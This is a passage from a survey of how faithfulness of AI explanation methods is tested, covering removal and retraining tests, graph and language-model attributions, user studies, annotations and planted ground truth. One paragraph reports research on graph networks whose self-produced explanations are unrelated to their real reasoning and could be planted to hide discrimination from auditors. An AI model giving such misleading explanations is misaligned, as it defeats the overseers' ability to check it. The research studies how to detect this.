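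Explanation methods often have their own removal rules. Integrated Gradients, for example, measures importance relative to a blank input, and the tester has to decide what counts as blank. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that a test can be biased if its replacement values differ from the ones the explanation method assumed. But if the replacement values vary by method, the methods are no longer compared on the same test, and there doesn't seem to be a fully satisfactory solution.

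### When altered inputs look strange

Suppose a tester covers the marked part of a hip X-ray with a grey square and the network's fracture score falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The score may have fallen because the square hid evidence the network was using, or because the training images had no grey squares and the network reacted to the square itself. Researchers call such an input *out of distribution* because it is unlike the data the model learned from. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation*, tests that don't retrain the model are harder to trust because these two effects are difficult to separate.

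The strangeness of masked inputs can push predictions in a consistent direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant regions of medical images moved a model's predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. For such a model, covering almost any region would lower the score for "tumour", so a deletion test would make even a poor explanation of a tumour diagnosis look good. It would also tend to raise the score for "healthy", making a good explanation of a healthy result look bad. The paper proposes a correction for this shift.

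*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds a trade-off in choosing a removal rule. It compares rules for images by how much information they remove and how far they push the image from the training data. The rules that remove information more effectively also push the image away from the training data sooner, and inpainting does not avoid this trade-off. The paper also points out that an insertion test starts from an image unlike the training data, so it favours whichever attribution method brings the model back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, which may not be the method that best identifies what the model used.

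### Remove and retrain

If a model has never seen altered inputs, one remedy is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this method, called *remove and retrain* (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester computes an explanation for every image in the dataset, replaces the highest-ranked pixels of each with a constant value, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate on altered test images, the removed pixels held information that it could not recover from the rest. The tester repeats this with increasing shares of the pixels, and with a random ranking for comparison.

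The new network has been trained on images with grey squares, so the squares should not lower its accuracy just because they are unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. Accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed, the point at which the test began removing informative ones.

The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of explanation method and share of pixels, to average out chance differences between training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods and five shares, with three runs for each combination, or 120 training runs in total. That was too many for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the test used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

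A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) says that the ordinary deletion test measures one particular model, whereas ROAR measures a series of retrained ones, so its result reflects how well an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset. For example, suppose reviews containing "excellent" nearly always contain "superb" too, and the trained model uses only "excellent". An accurate explanation marks "excellent". ROAR deletes that word from every review and trains a new model, which learns to use "superb" and is just as accurate. The accurate explanation therefore gets a bad score, and an explanation that marked both words would score better, even though the original model ignores "superb".

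Hooker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are gone. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common form for faithfulness tests because that form assumes a fixed model.

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing CIFAR-10 pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP did not lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The first three methods may have chosen unimportant pixels, but redundancy may also explain the result. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so if a method's top pixels are scattered, a retrained network can infer much of what is missing from the pixels around them. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so the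 test removes whole patches.

The researchers suspected that smoothness was helping, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and its result rose to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related measure, ROAD. A good ROAR result for a heatmap method is therefore weak evidence unless the maps from the methods it is compared with are about as smooth.

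### Time series: the result depends on the class

Baer and colleagues tested whether removal tests work equally well for every class a model can predict. They trained two kinds of network on each of four public datasets of measurements over time, and explained the predictions with five attribution methods. They used a *degradation score*, which partly controls for the effect of strange inputs. The tester replaces time points in steps of 2%, up to half of the series, first in order from most to least important and then in the reverse order. The score is the average gap between the two resulting curves of the model's output. If replacing any values disrupts the model, both curves fall and the gap stays small. A score of 1 is ideal, 0 means that the order made no difference, and a negative score means that the output fell more when the points ranked least important were replaced first.

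Replacing values with zero or a local average often gave the highest scores, but the best rule varied with the dataset and the network. On two of the datasets, for example, random noise worked relatively well for one kind of network but not for the other. Plain gradients often scored around zero or below.

Baer and colleagues found that scores could be high for one class and low for another, and that the removal rules with the best overall results often had the largest differences between classes. They think the models had learned to associate certain values with certain classes. If a flat line at zero resembles the series in one class, replacing important points with zero can strengthen a prediction of that class, even when the explanation is accurate. Masking produced the same pattern for "tumour" and "healthy". This effect may also help explain an earlier result by Schlegel and colleagues,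 who tried 16 removal rules and found that, for most datasets, no more than about 60% of the predictions ever changed.

An average over all classes hides such differences. If a method scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, the average is 0.5, which looks respectable. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of half the difference between the two scores, which lowers the result to 0 here.

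The penalty is a useful warning, but a low score for one class could be the fault of either the explanation or the test. Some predictions may rest on the absence of something. When a network classifies a hip as not broken, there may be no region whose removal would change the prediction to a fracture. Testing on artificial data can help. Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generate time series in which they know which segment determines the class, so they can compare each class's removal score with how well the attribution located that segment.

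### Graphs: two ways to remove an edge

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly receives messages from its neighbours, combines them and updates its state. An explanation often ranks the edges by importance, and the tester removes the highest-ranked ones.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, show that this instruction is ambiguous. The tester can delete the edge from the graph, so that the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours, or keep the edge and set its message to zero. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, each of which sends the value 6, so the average is 6. If the tester deletes two of the edges, the node averages the one remaining message and still gets 6, so the edges appear to make no difference.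 If the tester instead sets those two messages to zero, the node gets (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, so the same edges appear to have a large effect.

Deleting an edge and silencing it are equivalent for networks that simply add up the messages. Di Mauro and colleagues confirmed this on nine datasets with GIN, a design of this kind, where the results agreed to within 0.00001. They also tested two designs that weight each message according to the node's other connections. They used Integrated Gradients to build two rankings of the edges, one based on deleting and one on silencing, and scored each ranking both ways.

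In 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that the researchers could report, the comparison between the two rankings depended on the rule used to remove edges. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the removal rule that had produced it. So an explanation method can gain an advantage just by sharing a removal rule with the test. The pattern was weaker with another explanation method, GNNExplainer, appearing in only four of the 11 combinations. The researchers call that part exploratory because repeated runs of GNNExplainer often disagreed. They don't claim that either removal rule is correct. They recommend reporting which one was used, and trying both when the question being asked doesn't determine the choice.

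Removal can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) notes that keeping only the highest-ranked edges often leaves disconnected fragments, whereas the training graphs are typically connected. It addresses this by building a connected subgraph one edge at a time. *GInX-Eval* (2023) instead retrains the network on the altered graphs, as ROAR does for images, which invites the objection that it tests a different model.

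Even a well-chosen removal rule may not be enough. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) shows that an explanation of a graph network can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso et al., 2026) examines networks designed to produce an explanation along with each prediction. Some of these networks predict as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach the label, and most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

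Such explanations can arise naturally, but someone could also plant them to hide a network's use of a sensitive attribute. An auditor who relied on a standard measure might then approve a network that discriminates. The paper proposes a measure that reliably marks both kinds of explanation as unfaithful.

### Language models: how many words remain

At each step, a language model that writes text assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary instead of producing a single class score. A test therefore has to compare the full set of probabilities for the original input with the full set for the altered input.

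Two such tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They treat each word's attribution as a probability instead of keeping or deleting a fixed selection of words. In the sufficiency version, a word with an attribution of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying in the input, and the test sets the embeddings of words that don't stay to zero. In the comprehensiveness version, the same word has a 10% chance of staying. The aim is to use the whole attribution and avoid the strange inputs that come from cutting words out completely.

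Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this. A method that gives high numbers to many words keeps more of the input, so it can score well on sufficiency without identifying the right words. On film reviews, random attributions kept about 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and other sparse gradient methods kept 18 to 21. The random attributions beat six established methods on sufficiency, scoring 0.132 against 0.089 for the best of the six.

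Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the words. It raises a method's attributions to whatever power gives them the required average. For example, squaring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

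With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models in the main experiments, Llama and Mistral. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random attributions still beat three of the eight other methods on one model and two on the other, on average over five datasets. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but they acknowledge that its design suits this kind of measure and that it may do less well on tests that use only the ranking.

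Even with the correction, zeroed embeddings may still be unlike any natural text, as Huang and Chan note. The test also requires the full set of output probabilities and control over the embeddings, which rules out most paid services. So although the formula applies to any language model in principle, in practice it is mostly usable by people who can run the model themselves.

### Language models: steering internal features

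An attribution can also cover a model's internal features instead of its input words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions of this kind in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network described earlier that re-expresses a language model's internal signals. They used GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, and sentences from film reviews.

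Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether a sentence is positive. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method then scored each feature's importance to the probe's output. To check these scores, they *steered* GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time inside the model, and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. If the scores were right, the features with the largest scores should have had the largest effects.

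The main comparison covered 116 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, all of them active often enough and used by a simple linear probe. For that probe, the three methods give identical results, and the correlation between a feature's attributed importance and the size of its effect was 0.256. For a more complex probe, the correlation was 0.279 with SHAP and 0.278 with Integrated Gradients. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings. The attributions did not significantly predict whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful", but the linear probe's own weights did, with a correlation of 0.41.

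These results may also be weak because the attributions describe the probe, while steering tests GPT-2's behavior. If GPT-2 doesn't use the features the way the probe does, SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still predict the effects of steering badly. So the experiment is better evidence against using these attributions to learn how GPT-2 works than against SHAP as an account of the probe. It also covers only one layer of one small model, on a single task.

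Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a check with a known answer. They added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from another, and tested whether the attributions picked out the changed features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions. Attributions seem to detect the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence. GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions, so the measure of its behaviour was fairly noisy too.

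### Explanations in ordinary language

Language models can also explain their answers in sentences. Suppose a model labels a review positive and adds, "The writer praises the food and the service." This explanation has no numbers to put into the infidelity formula and no selected words to delete. It might imply that the label would change if the praise were removed, or that praise for the food alone would be enough. To test the explanation by computation, a person or a program must first turn it into a prediction about the model's output on another input.

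*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores explanations by how much they improve predictions of the model's behaviour. It finds that models' explanations of their own answers help, though some seriously mislead the predictor. Unlike a deletion curve, the result depends partly on who makes the predictions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit these explanations. Asking a model to explain itself may change its answer, so the explanation may not apply to the answer it would have given otherwise. A model can also give different outputs for the same input, so a tester can't rely on a single run. If a model calls an unchanged review positive in only eight of ten runs, one negative answer after the tester deletes a word is little evidence that the word mattered.

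## What is gained by leaving out participants and annotators?

A function-level test needs neither participants, who could show whether an explanation helps anyone, nor annotators, who could mark the evidence they think an explanation should contain. Leaving out participants usually saves more, because researchers must recruit them again for every new study, while one set of annotations can be used in many studies.

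### What participants cost

A simple study with lay people can be cheap. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each received £3.00 for predicting a simulated AI's decisions from heatmaps drawn over a curve, so the payments came to £600 before any fees. The study allowed 20 minutes per person, and the median time was 12 minutes and 18 seconds.

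A deletion test also avoids the user study's other steps, which took more work than the payments suggest. The team needed approval from Eindhoven University of Technology's ethics board. They registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan in advance, and wrote a comprehension check that screened out anyone who failed it twice. Two people separately classified all 200 written answers about how the AI decided, then had to discuss the 27 they disagreed about.

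Detecting small differences between explanations also requires many participants. With about 50 people in each of four groups, the Eindhoven study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. Detecting half that difference would have required about 800 people, four times as many, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. In a function-level test, a larger sample just takes more computing, although the amount can be large. One remove-and-retrain comparison required 120 training runs.

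Experts are harder to find than lay people. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) worked with eight professionals who score sleep recordings for arousals (brief interruptions of sleep). Each participant had about 12 hours of recordings to score, some unaided, some with an AI's output, and some with both the output and explanations. With only eight people, one unusual scorer can shift the results noticeably.

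Larger studies of clinicians take time. The Hospitalist describes one by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and others saw them without. The survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and covered 13 US states. Few research groups could run such a study for each new version of a heatmap method.

User studies are also hard to repeat. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, note that researchers can't easily rerun one with a revised design, but can compute an additional measure later with little effort. If someone invents a better faithfulness test, anyone who kept the model, inputs and heatmaps can apply it. Even an exact repeat of a user study with new participants may give a different result. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which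 people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with their cultural background.

### Other arguments against user studies

Nauta and colleagues collected several more arguments for computed tests. One, from Qi and colleagues, is that small changes to a method's settings can easily produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. For example, a heatmap method with four settings, each with six possible values, has 1,296 versions. Testing each version on 50 people at £3.00 each would require 64,800 participants and cost £194,400. A program could compare all the versions first, so that people would need to test only a handful.

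Both Herman and Ancona et al. argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, and so penalise methods that may reflect the network more closely. Suppose a network detects fractures partly from a faint change in texture along the whole bone. A faithful heatmap would be diffuse, but volunteers would probably prefer a neat red spot on the crack.

This objection applies mainly to studies that ask people which explanation they like. In forward simulation, a neat but false heatmap should often lead participants to the wrong answer. However, someone who recognises the bird in a photograph may predict the network's label from prior knowledge, without looking at the heatmap. Baer and colleagues therefore used artificial curves that nobody could classify from experience.

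Nauta and colleagues also pass on complaints that results from user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable", and that the online platforms that supply participants are largely unregulated and their workers poorly paid. Poor pay seems a reason to pay people properly rather than to stop running user studies. The Eindhoven payment works out at £9 an hour, based on the estimated 20 minutes.

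Greenberg and Buxton, writing about usability testing in general, warn that testing an early design on users can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one. Miller takes this as a reason to use computed measures in place of user tests early in development.

Sokol and Vogt also find the results of user studies inconsistent. In some, explanations help less than expected or have no effect, and in others they make people worse at the task. This is partly because an explanation can make people believe they understand a system when they don't. Sokol and Vogt compare this with a 1978 photocopier experiment that used "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information. Such explanations would probably score well in a study where participants report only whether they understand.

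### What only people can show

Despite these arguments, a computed test cannot show that an explanation helps someone. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose four criteria for evaluating explanations in medical devices: consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness. They say that developers can evaluate the first three on data they already have. To evaluate usefulness, researchers have to compare how well and how fast medical professionals do the task with and without the explanation.

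Some effects on readers would be very hard to predict from the explanation alone. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which Fuxin and colleagues tested structured attention graphs, which show several combinations of image regions that would each be enough for the network's answer. Participants took on average 140% longer to process these graphs and answer questions than they did with ordinary heatmaps. When the researchers added interactive arrows that highlighted similar images, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. The arrows changed how people read the graphs, but a removal test would have given the same score with or without them.

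In the sleep study, Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations helped most when the professionals used the AI to check scoring they had already finished. Their median performance at finding individual arousals was then about 30% better than with the AI's output alone, although the work took longer. The explained version also displayed the AI's confidence and decision threshold, so the heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement. No function-level test measures the effect of timing, because the explanations were the same whether the professionals saw them at the start or at the end, and any score computed from them would have been the same too.

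Jabbour's study of clinicians is less encouraging. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when clinicians saw a standard AI's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, and explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations had openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithfulness test could have given these explanations a high score because they showed what was wrong with the AI.

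In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) compare untested explanations to a drug sold without clinical trials because it worked in mice. They also answer the objection that participants are biased or unrepresentative, arguing that the datasets used to measure a model's accuracy have the same faults, yet nobody concludes that accuracy needs no testing. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to drop user studies altogether, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that a user study is a poor way to find out whether a heatmap is faithful.

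Sokol and Vogt separate whether an explanation is correct from whether it is effective. An incorrect explanation can do harm if it is effective, because people will act on it, while producing a correct but ineffective one is wasted effort. They conclude that the calculation behind an explanation mostly needs computed tests, and that how people see and use the result needs user studies. On this view, someone who invents a faster way to find counterfactuals only needs to check the algorithm, because earlier experiments have already tested counterfactuals on people.

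This would avoid many unnecessary studies, but only if the earlier experiments apply to the new case. Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that user study results often don't transfer from one setting to another. If loan applicants found counterfactuals helpful, for example, that is weak evidence that radiologists will.

### How often researchers involve people

Suh and colleagues tried to count how many papers on explainable AI test their claims on people. With a librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. They then searched for the same terms combined with phrases about human testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", which left 253. They read these and rejected 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had evaluated something with people,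 or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

This figure underestimates how many papers include a user study. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any paper that mentions its participants only in the main text. It also required "human" or "user" to come just before one of a few words, including "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview". "Study" was not among them, so "user study" alone would not count. For example, the abstract of the Eindhoven paper would not match, although 200 people took part.

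The total of 18,254 also includes many papers that may not need participants. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some scientists use explanations to make discoveries, which subject experts can check directly, but they think such papers are a small minority. They add that even if their search had missed nine out of ten user studies, the share of papers with one would still be only 7%.

Nauta and colleagues found a much higher share by reading 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About 69 of them (22%) included a user study, and about 16 of those (23%, or 5% of the total) used domain experts. A third of all the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few heatmaps that looked right. The share with a user study stayed at around 20% over the years, while the use of quantitative tests grew slightly.

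The two counts differ by a factor of about 30, partly because they describe different groups of papers. A researcher who proposes a new method at a leading conference has more reason to test it than someone who applies an old method to hospital records. The limits of the keyword search probably also explain much of the gap. The 22% is the better figure for papers that introduce a method, at least up to 2020, and the 0.7% is best read as a minimum for the whole field.

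Both counts include weak studies. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some only asked participants whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. We would learn more from a careful function-level test than from a study like that.

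### How comparison with annotations works

Suh and colleagues did not count comparison with human-marked data as validation with humans. It is a separate kind of evidence with different requirements. Experts have to mark the data once, and then a program can score any number of explanations. Sometimes the marks already exist, because researchers outlined objects in photographs for another purpose.

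For text, as in the ERASER benchmark, annotators mark the words that they consider evidence for the right answer. A program can then compare these with the words in a rationale:

precision = the share of the rationale's words that annotators marked

recall = the share of the annotators' words that the rationale contains

Suppose annotators mark "excellent", "superb" and "prompt" in a restaurant review, and the rationale consists of "excellent" and "cocktails". One of the rationale's two words is marked, so precision is 1/2. It contains one of the three marked words, so recall is 1/3. These scores depend on the annotators' instructions. If they had been told to mark only enough words to justify the label, they might have stopped at "excellent", and recall would have been 1.

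For images, one of the simplest comparisons is the *pointing game*. The online version of Dembinsky and colleagues' review describes it as a check on whether the features with the highest attributions lie inside the region that people marked. The tester can take the hottest pixel of each heatmap, ignore the rest, and count the share of images in which that pixel falls inside the marked region. If it does in 80 of 100 images, the score is 0.8.

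A stricter measure is *intersection over union*, the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. For example, a radiologist outlines 1,000 pixels of a chest X-ray that show signs of pneumonia, and the heatmap highlights 1,500 pixels, 500 of them inside the outline. Together the two regions cover 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The same heatmap would pass the pointing game if its hottest pixel were inside the outline. The score also depends on how bright the tester decides a pixel must be to count as highlighted.

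Researchers can also compare a written explanation with a human-written justification, using measures of shared wording from translation and summarisation research, such as BLEU and ROUGE. These measures can penalise an explanation that gives the same reason in different words.

Annotators don't always mark everything that experts use. Lago and colleagues point out that radiologists also look at the tissue around a lesion, and suggest tracking their eye movements to find out which parts of the image matter to them. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would again require experts' time.

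### Why a match does not show faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object that agreement with people shows plausibility, not faithfulness. If a hospital replaced its network with one that worked quite differently, the radiologist's outlines would stay the same. A match with the outlines can therefore support a claim about the network only if we assume that the network uses the same evidence as the radiologist. But whether it does is one of the things people want to learn from an explanation.

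According to DFKI, such comparisons usually rest on the assumption that a model which predicts accurately must be using the intended evidence. This can be wrong because the model may have learned a coincidence in the data or found real evidence that the annotators overlooked. Fan and colleagues recommend scoring only examples on which the model is both right and confident. That removes some bad cases, but a model that relies on a coincidence can still be right and confident as long as the coincidence lasts.

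Suppose that a network predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays collected at two hospitals. One of them treats many more pneumonia patients, and its X-rays carry a small metal tag in the corner. A network could do well by examining the lungs or by looking for the tag. Now a heatmap method explains the network's output for a patient from that hospital who does have pneumonia. The network's score is 0.9, and it would be 0.2 without the evidence that the network uses. There are four possibilities:

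| The network uses | The heatmap marks | Match with the radiologist's outline | Score after covering the marked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lung | The lung | High | 0.2 |
| The tag | The lung | High | 0.9 |
| The lung | The tag | Low | 0.9 |
| The tag | The tag | Low | 0.2 |

In the first case, the network and the heatmap are both sound. In the second, the heatmap hides the network's fault, and a doctor who trusts it may keep using a network that will fail at a hospital without tags. Dembinsky and colleagues consider this more serious than the third case, where a false heatmap makes people distrust a good network. In the fourth case, the network is bad and the heatmap accurately shows this.

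The comparison with the radiologist's outline gives the same result in the first two cases, although the heatmap is faithful in one and false in the other. It also gives a low score to the faithful heatmap in the fourth case. The removal test separates faithful heatmaps from false ones, but it gives the same result for the first and fourth cases, so it can't show that the fourth network is unsafe. The two results together distinguish all four cases. Real results would be less clear, because covering part of an image can itself disturb a network, and a network may use both the lung and the tag.

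Lago and colleagues give a similar example, in which a heatmap highlights patient information in the background of a tumour image. They want developers to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. However, their framework tests consistency first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and only explanations that pass all three go on to medical experts. If developers applied this order strictly, they would reject the heatmap in the fourth case before checking whether it was faithful. It would be safer to test faithfulness before plausibility.

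This confusion matters because researchers often measure only agreement with people. Nauta and colleagues divide explanation quality into twelve properties. They found 73 papers that introduced a method and measured only one of these properties, often *coherence*, their term for plausibility.

### What annotations can still do

If other tests give good reason to think that an explanation is faithful, a poor match with annotations becomes evidence about the model. A hospital could run a trusted heatmap method on 10,000 X-rays and have a program list those where most of the highlighted area lies outside the lungs. If nearly all of them came from one hospital, someone should check whether those images have a tag in the corner that the model may be relying on. The program would spare radiologists from examining 10,000 heatmaps and avoid errors caused by fatigue.

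Such a check might have been useful in Jabbour's study, where explanations pointed to low bone density and clinicians were misled anyway. A program that compared the highlighted regions with outlines of the lungs could have flagged the images before any clinician saw them. Clinicians would then not have to spot the fault themselves, although the outlines would still have to be produced.

A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. If a network correctly detects an illness from a sign that radiologists don't usually look for, a faithful heatmap will disagree with their outlines. One way to check is to test the network on patients from a new hospital, where a network that depends on the tag should do badly and one that has found a real sign of disease should continue to do well.

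Annotations are also appropriate when the tester wants to measure plausibility. A developer may need to know whether a heatmap will seem reasonable to doctors, who tend to trust a system more when they agree with it. The heatmap's overlap with expert outlines gives a quick first estimate.

### Planting the answer in the data

Planted ground truth gives researchers a known answer without annotators. Inserting words into training texts is one way to create it, and DFKI lists several others. Researchers can build pictures from simple shapes and label them by a rule, such as whether a triangle is present. They can fill a table with random numbers and calculate the label from two of the columns. They can also insert a small trigger pattern that changes a network's answer, or arrange several photographs in a grid so that the evidence for a class lies in one tile.

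Explanations can be scored in the same way as with annotations, for example by the pointing game or intersection over union, but the marks now record the rule that produced the labels. Synthetic data also make removal tests easier. The experimenter can generate the same picture without the triangle, rather than cover the triangle with a grey square, and the new picture will look like those the network trained on.

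The main objection is that the model may not use the planted feature. Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy does not guarantee that it does, though researchers commonly assume so. Nauta and colleagues recommend checking this assumption, for example by reporting almost perfect accuracy. That rules out a network that has failed to learn the task, but there may be more than one way to learn it. If the triangles are white and the background is dark, pictures with a triangle are slightly brighter overall. A network could label every picture correctly by measuring brightness. A faithful heatmap would then cover the whole picture, and the test would count this as a failure of the explanation.

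The experimenter can check whether a network uses a suspected feature by changing only that feature. Replacing each triangle with a square of the same area and brightness should change the output of a network that detects triangles, but not of one that measures brightness. Bastings and colleagues similarly verify that a model uses the words they inserted as shortcuts. Even if the output changes when the triangles are replaced, the network might recognise a triangle from a single corner. A faithful heatmap would then mark only that corner and overlap little with the whole shape.

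Lago and colleagues measure plausibility and faithfulness separately in their own example. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion at an exactly known position, to compare two heatmap methods, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Although nobody had to annotate the lesions, they treat overlap with the lesion as a measure of plausibility. They measured faithfulness by scrambling the network and by hiding the most highlighted region. This separation seems right, because the lesion's position shows where the disease is, but the network could still have relied on something else. Ablation-CAM did better on both measures.

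### Planting the answer in the model

A tester can also apply the explanation method to a model simple enough for people to read, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Because the tester can see which features the model uses, they can compare the explanation with the model itself. Nauta and colleagues call this a *white box check*.

The correct explanation may still be unclear. The tester knows everything about the model for the three-word review, yet an attribution could reasonably give "excellent" either 0.15, its share of a joint effect, or 0, the effect of removing it alone. The tester has to decide what the attribution should measure before marking it right or wrong.

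The Eindhoven study avoided doubts about the model by using the rule that generated the curves in place of a real AI. The researchers drew the heatmaps themselves and chose how much error to include. This let them study how people respond to explanations of known accuracy, but the same set-up can't test a method that produces explanations.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of a known model to explanations in words and code. It contains more than 2,000 small functions with known descriptions, designed to resemble parts of trained neural networks. About 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters, such as a function that reverses a word and then changes one letter. Others respond to a subject, such as plants, or map one fact to another, such as a country to its capital. Some functions contain noise or exceptions. For example, one returns a country's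 capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined".

The system under test, which Schwettmann and colleagues call an interpreter, can't see how a function works. It chooses inputs, observes the outputs and eventually describes the function. For numbers, it also writes a program g that should imitate the true function f, and the benchmark calculates a normalised error:

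error = the average of (f(x) − g(x))² / the average of f(x)²

The average covers inputs from −128 to 128, and an error below 0.1 counts as success. If the true function is f(x) = x, an interpreter's program g(x) = 0.8x has an error of 0.2² = 0.04 and succeeds, while g(x) = 0.6x has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 and fails. For functions on strings, the program's outputs must match the true function's exactly on ten test inputs.

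Descriptions in ordinary language need a different test, one that doesn't require a person to judge the wording. A second language model reads the description and three input-output pairs, one from the true function and two from other functions, and has to choose the pair that fits. If the interpreter wrote that the function gives a country's capital, the second model should choose "Germany, Berlin" over "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red".

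The best interpreter in 2023, a language model that could run its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour but miss local details, such as an exception for one group of countries. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. But leaving out exceptions is a serious fault if the aim is to find where a model goes wrong.

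The usual objection to planted answers still applies to part of FIND. Its functions on numbers and strings are mostly ordinary programs, so their descriptions are true by construction. But for the functions about subjects and facts, the researchers instructed a language model called Vicuna to behave in a certain way, and the description is correct only if Vicuna follows the instructions. To check this, they had people list concepts related to each subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, Vicuna's average score was 0.85 for ten related concepts per subject and 0.08 for ten unrelated ones. The researchers therefore still relied on human annotations to confirm the planted answers in this part of the benchmark.

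## Do different function-level tests agree with one another?

Often they don't. Two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, even when the tester computes both scores correctly.

The three-word review, where *a* or *b* adds 0.3 to a starting score of 0.5 and *c* adds 0.1, is enough to show this. Suppose one rationale contains only *a* and another only *c*:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
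|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| {*c*} | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |

The rationale {*a*} does better on sufficiency because *a* alone nearly restores the score, while {*c*} does better on comprehensiveness because *c* is the only word whose removal alone changes the score.

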